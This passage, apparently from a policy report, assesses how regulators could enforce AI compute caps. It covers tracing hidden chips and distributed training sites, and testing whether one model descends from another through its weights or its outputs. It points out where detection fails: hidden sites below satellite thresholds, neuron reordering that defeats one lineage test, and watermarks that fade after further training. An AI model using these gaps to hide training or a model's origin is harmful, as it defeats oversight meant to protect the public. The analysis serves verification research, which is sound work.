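Chip logs and meters work only on chips that inspectors can reach. Koopmanschap and Barten think that existing methods could control known chips well enough today. Inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and repeated workloads would provide most of the assurance, and inspectors could switch the chips off if doubt remained. They also think new chips could be tracked, because so few companies can make them. Their technical assessment leaves out law, cost and sovereignty.

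Finding chips that are already hidden is the weakest part of detection. Epoch AI had reportedly traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, and had located buildings housing 15 percent of the total. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly because their cooling equipment is visible. That threshold comes from one study, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

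That limit is too high for the caps under discussion. At 40 percent utilisation, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about one month and 10^25 in about ten. Intelligence agencies may do better than published research, but these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Monitoring based on cluster size also works less well when training is spread over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes extending the 16-H100 limit in MIRI's draft agreement to cover memory as well as speed, so that any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory would need registration. MIRI calculates that this would nearly double the cost of an illicit distributed training operation and require five times as many sites.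 These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from much smaller experiments.

The other countermeasures don't depend on cluster size. Governments would register nearly all existing chips when the agreement started, which would leave few for secret use. They would also protect and reward whistleblowers, because any operation that needs technicians at tens of thousands of sites runs a serious risk that one of them will report it. The United States and China could also inspect suspicious sites at short notice and look for links to other sites.

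### Testing descent through weights

When records are missing or false, a regulator can examine the finished models. Public labels are poor evidence of a model's origin. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes that anyone who redistributes a model can falsify its description. A hash can prove that a registered teacher model's file is unchanged, but it can't prove that a new model descends from that teacher, because the new model's weights are different.

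Statistical tests can show that one model descends from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that pairs each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in the other. Neurons can take any order within a layer, so if the partners mostly occupy the same positions, the models almost certainly share a starting point. Among 21 models of the same design, the test identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had received further training equal to 37.5 percent of its ancestor's, which exceeds the one-third threshold for downstream modifiers.

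Someone could defeat this test by reordering a model's neurons, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test that realigns the neurons first and also works across different model designs. They could still use it to identify a model's origin after retraining individual layers from scratch, but it doesn't give an exact probability of error.

*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) measures the distance between any two language models from their weights. It found 98.8 percent of 83 documented parent–child pairs while wrongly linking 1 percent of unrelated models from different companies. When unrelated models from the same company were included, it found 94.0 percent at the same error rate. PhyloLM, an older method that compares only the models' answers, found 66.3 and 61.5 percent in the same two tests. The table gives typical distances on both measures. On the weight measure, identical models score 0 and unrelated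 ones about 1.57.

| Relationship | Distance by weights | Distance by answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Merged model and one of its parents | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Model before and after much further pre-training | 1.44 | 0.43 |
| Student and teacher | 1.57 | 0.99 |
| Unrelated models, same company | 1.57 | 0.78 |
| Unrelated models, different companies | 1.57 | 1.16 |

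Merged models are easy to recognise, which helps with case 2. Models that have had long further training are harder to recognise, which matters for cases 1 and 5, where the later runs at least double the compute. The distance between such a model and its original is still smaller than the distance between unrelated models, but not by much. Ritch's method missed only one pair, a larger model and a smaller one that Meta had made by cutting it down and then distilling into the result. Ritch did not test the method against anyone trying to hide a model's origin, and most of the models tested were small.

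Comparing 1,000 models with 8 billion parameters each costs only about $30. But 1,000 models make 499,500 pairs, so a 1 percent error rate would produce nearly 5,000 false matches. A regulator should therefore treat a match as grounds for requesting records.

A match also doesn't show which model came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats this as a separate problem and uses a third model from the same family to work out the order. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* scores every possible parent-child pair and picks the tree with the best total score, but a tree can't represent a merged model with two parents. No ancestry test shows how much compute the parent's training used, so the regulator still needs a declared or estimated figure.

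The tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Ritch require the models' weights, which most leading companies keep secret. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses only the models' answers, and checks whether two models agree more than unrelated models do. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives exact error rates by using the order in which the original model saw its training data. This test is expensive to run and requires the original developer to disclose at least part of that order.

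### Testing descent through outputs

Weight tests don't link a student model to its teacher if the student learned only from the teacher's text. Similar answers are also weak evidence of distillation. In Ritch's comparison, unrelated models from the same company were closer to each other than students were to their teachers. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that shared phrases don't reliably identify a teacher. Grammatical patterns worked better, but only for picking the teacher from a list of candidates.

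*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with an earlier version of itself. It measures how much more likely the newer version is to produce each candidate teacher's text, and names the candidate with the largest increase. This method picked the right teacher from ten candidates for all seven real distilled models tested. Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher was harder, as the table shows. Another approach uses watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a company adds to its model's text and can recognise with a secret key. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, looked for traces of a teacher's watermark in 1,200 student models for each watermark setting. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026) trained sample models with and without a teacher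 and checked which group a suspect model resembled.

| Test | What the examiner needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues | Earlier version of the suspect, its token probabilities, the teachers' text | 82.9% correct for new students, 60.5% for new teachers (guessing gives 50%) |
| Chang and colleagues | Watermarked teacher, its secret key, the suspect's answers | 79% or 45% of students found, depending on the watermark, at 0.1% false positives |
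| Chen and Du | Teacher's reasoning text, the suspect's token probabilities, many sample models | All students found at a 2% significance level, with one teacher and one type of student |

Each test has a serious weakness. Rawat and colleagues' method failed completely when it had only the teacher's final answers, without the written reasoning that many companies now hide. When the true teacher was removed from the list of candidates, the method named a wrong model for 5 of 19 students. It can also be too sensitive for a counting rule. It identified the right teacher after a student had learned from just 32 examples, so a match may reflect a trivial amount of distillation.

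Watermark tests have the opposite problem, because they can miss distillation that did happen. Chang and colleagues detected it no better than chance when at most 10 percent of the training examples carried the watermark, and in case 3 only about 3 percent of the student's tokens come from the teacher. Further training on ordinary text also weakened the signal in the student's answers, although an examiner with the student's weights and the original training text could still find it. The method can't work for teachers without a watermark, such as Llama 3.1 405B. Anthropic began watermarking text from new Claude models only in August 2026.

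Regulators can therefore show fairly well that one model descends from another through its weights if they have both models, while a test for distillation usually needs help from the teacher's owner. The owner's records of who requested how much text may be better evidence than such a test. Rawat and colleagues note that AI companies already rely mainly on these records to catch distillation. If a cap counts teachers, regulators could require companies to report customers who buy unusually large amounts of output, and pool the reports as with cloud computing. If a developer runs an open teacher on its own chips, no seller has any records, and the regulator would depend on the student's training transcript and on employees willing to talk.
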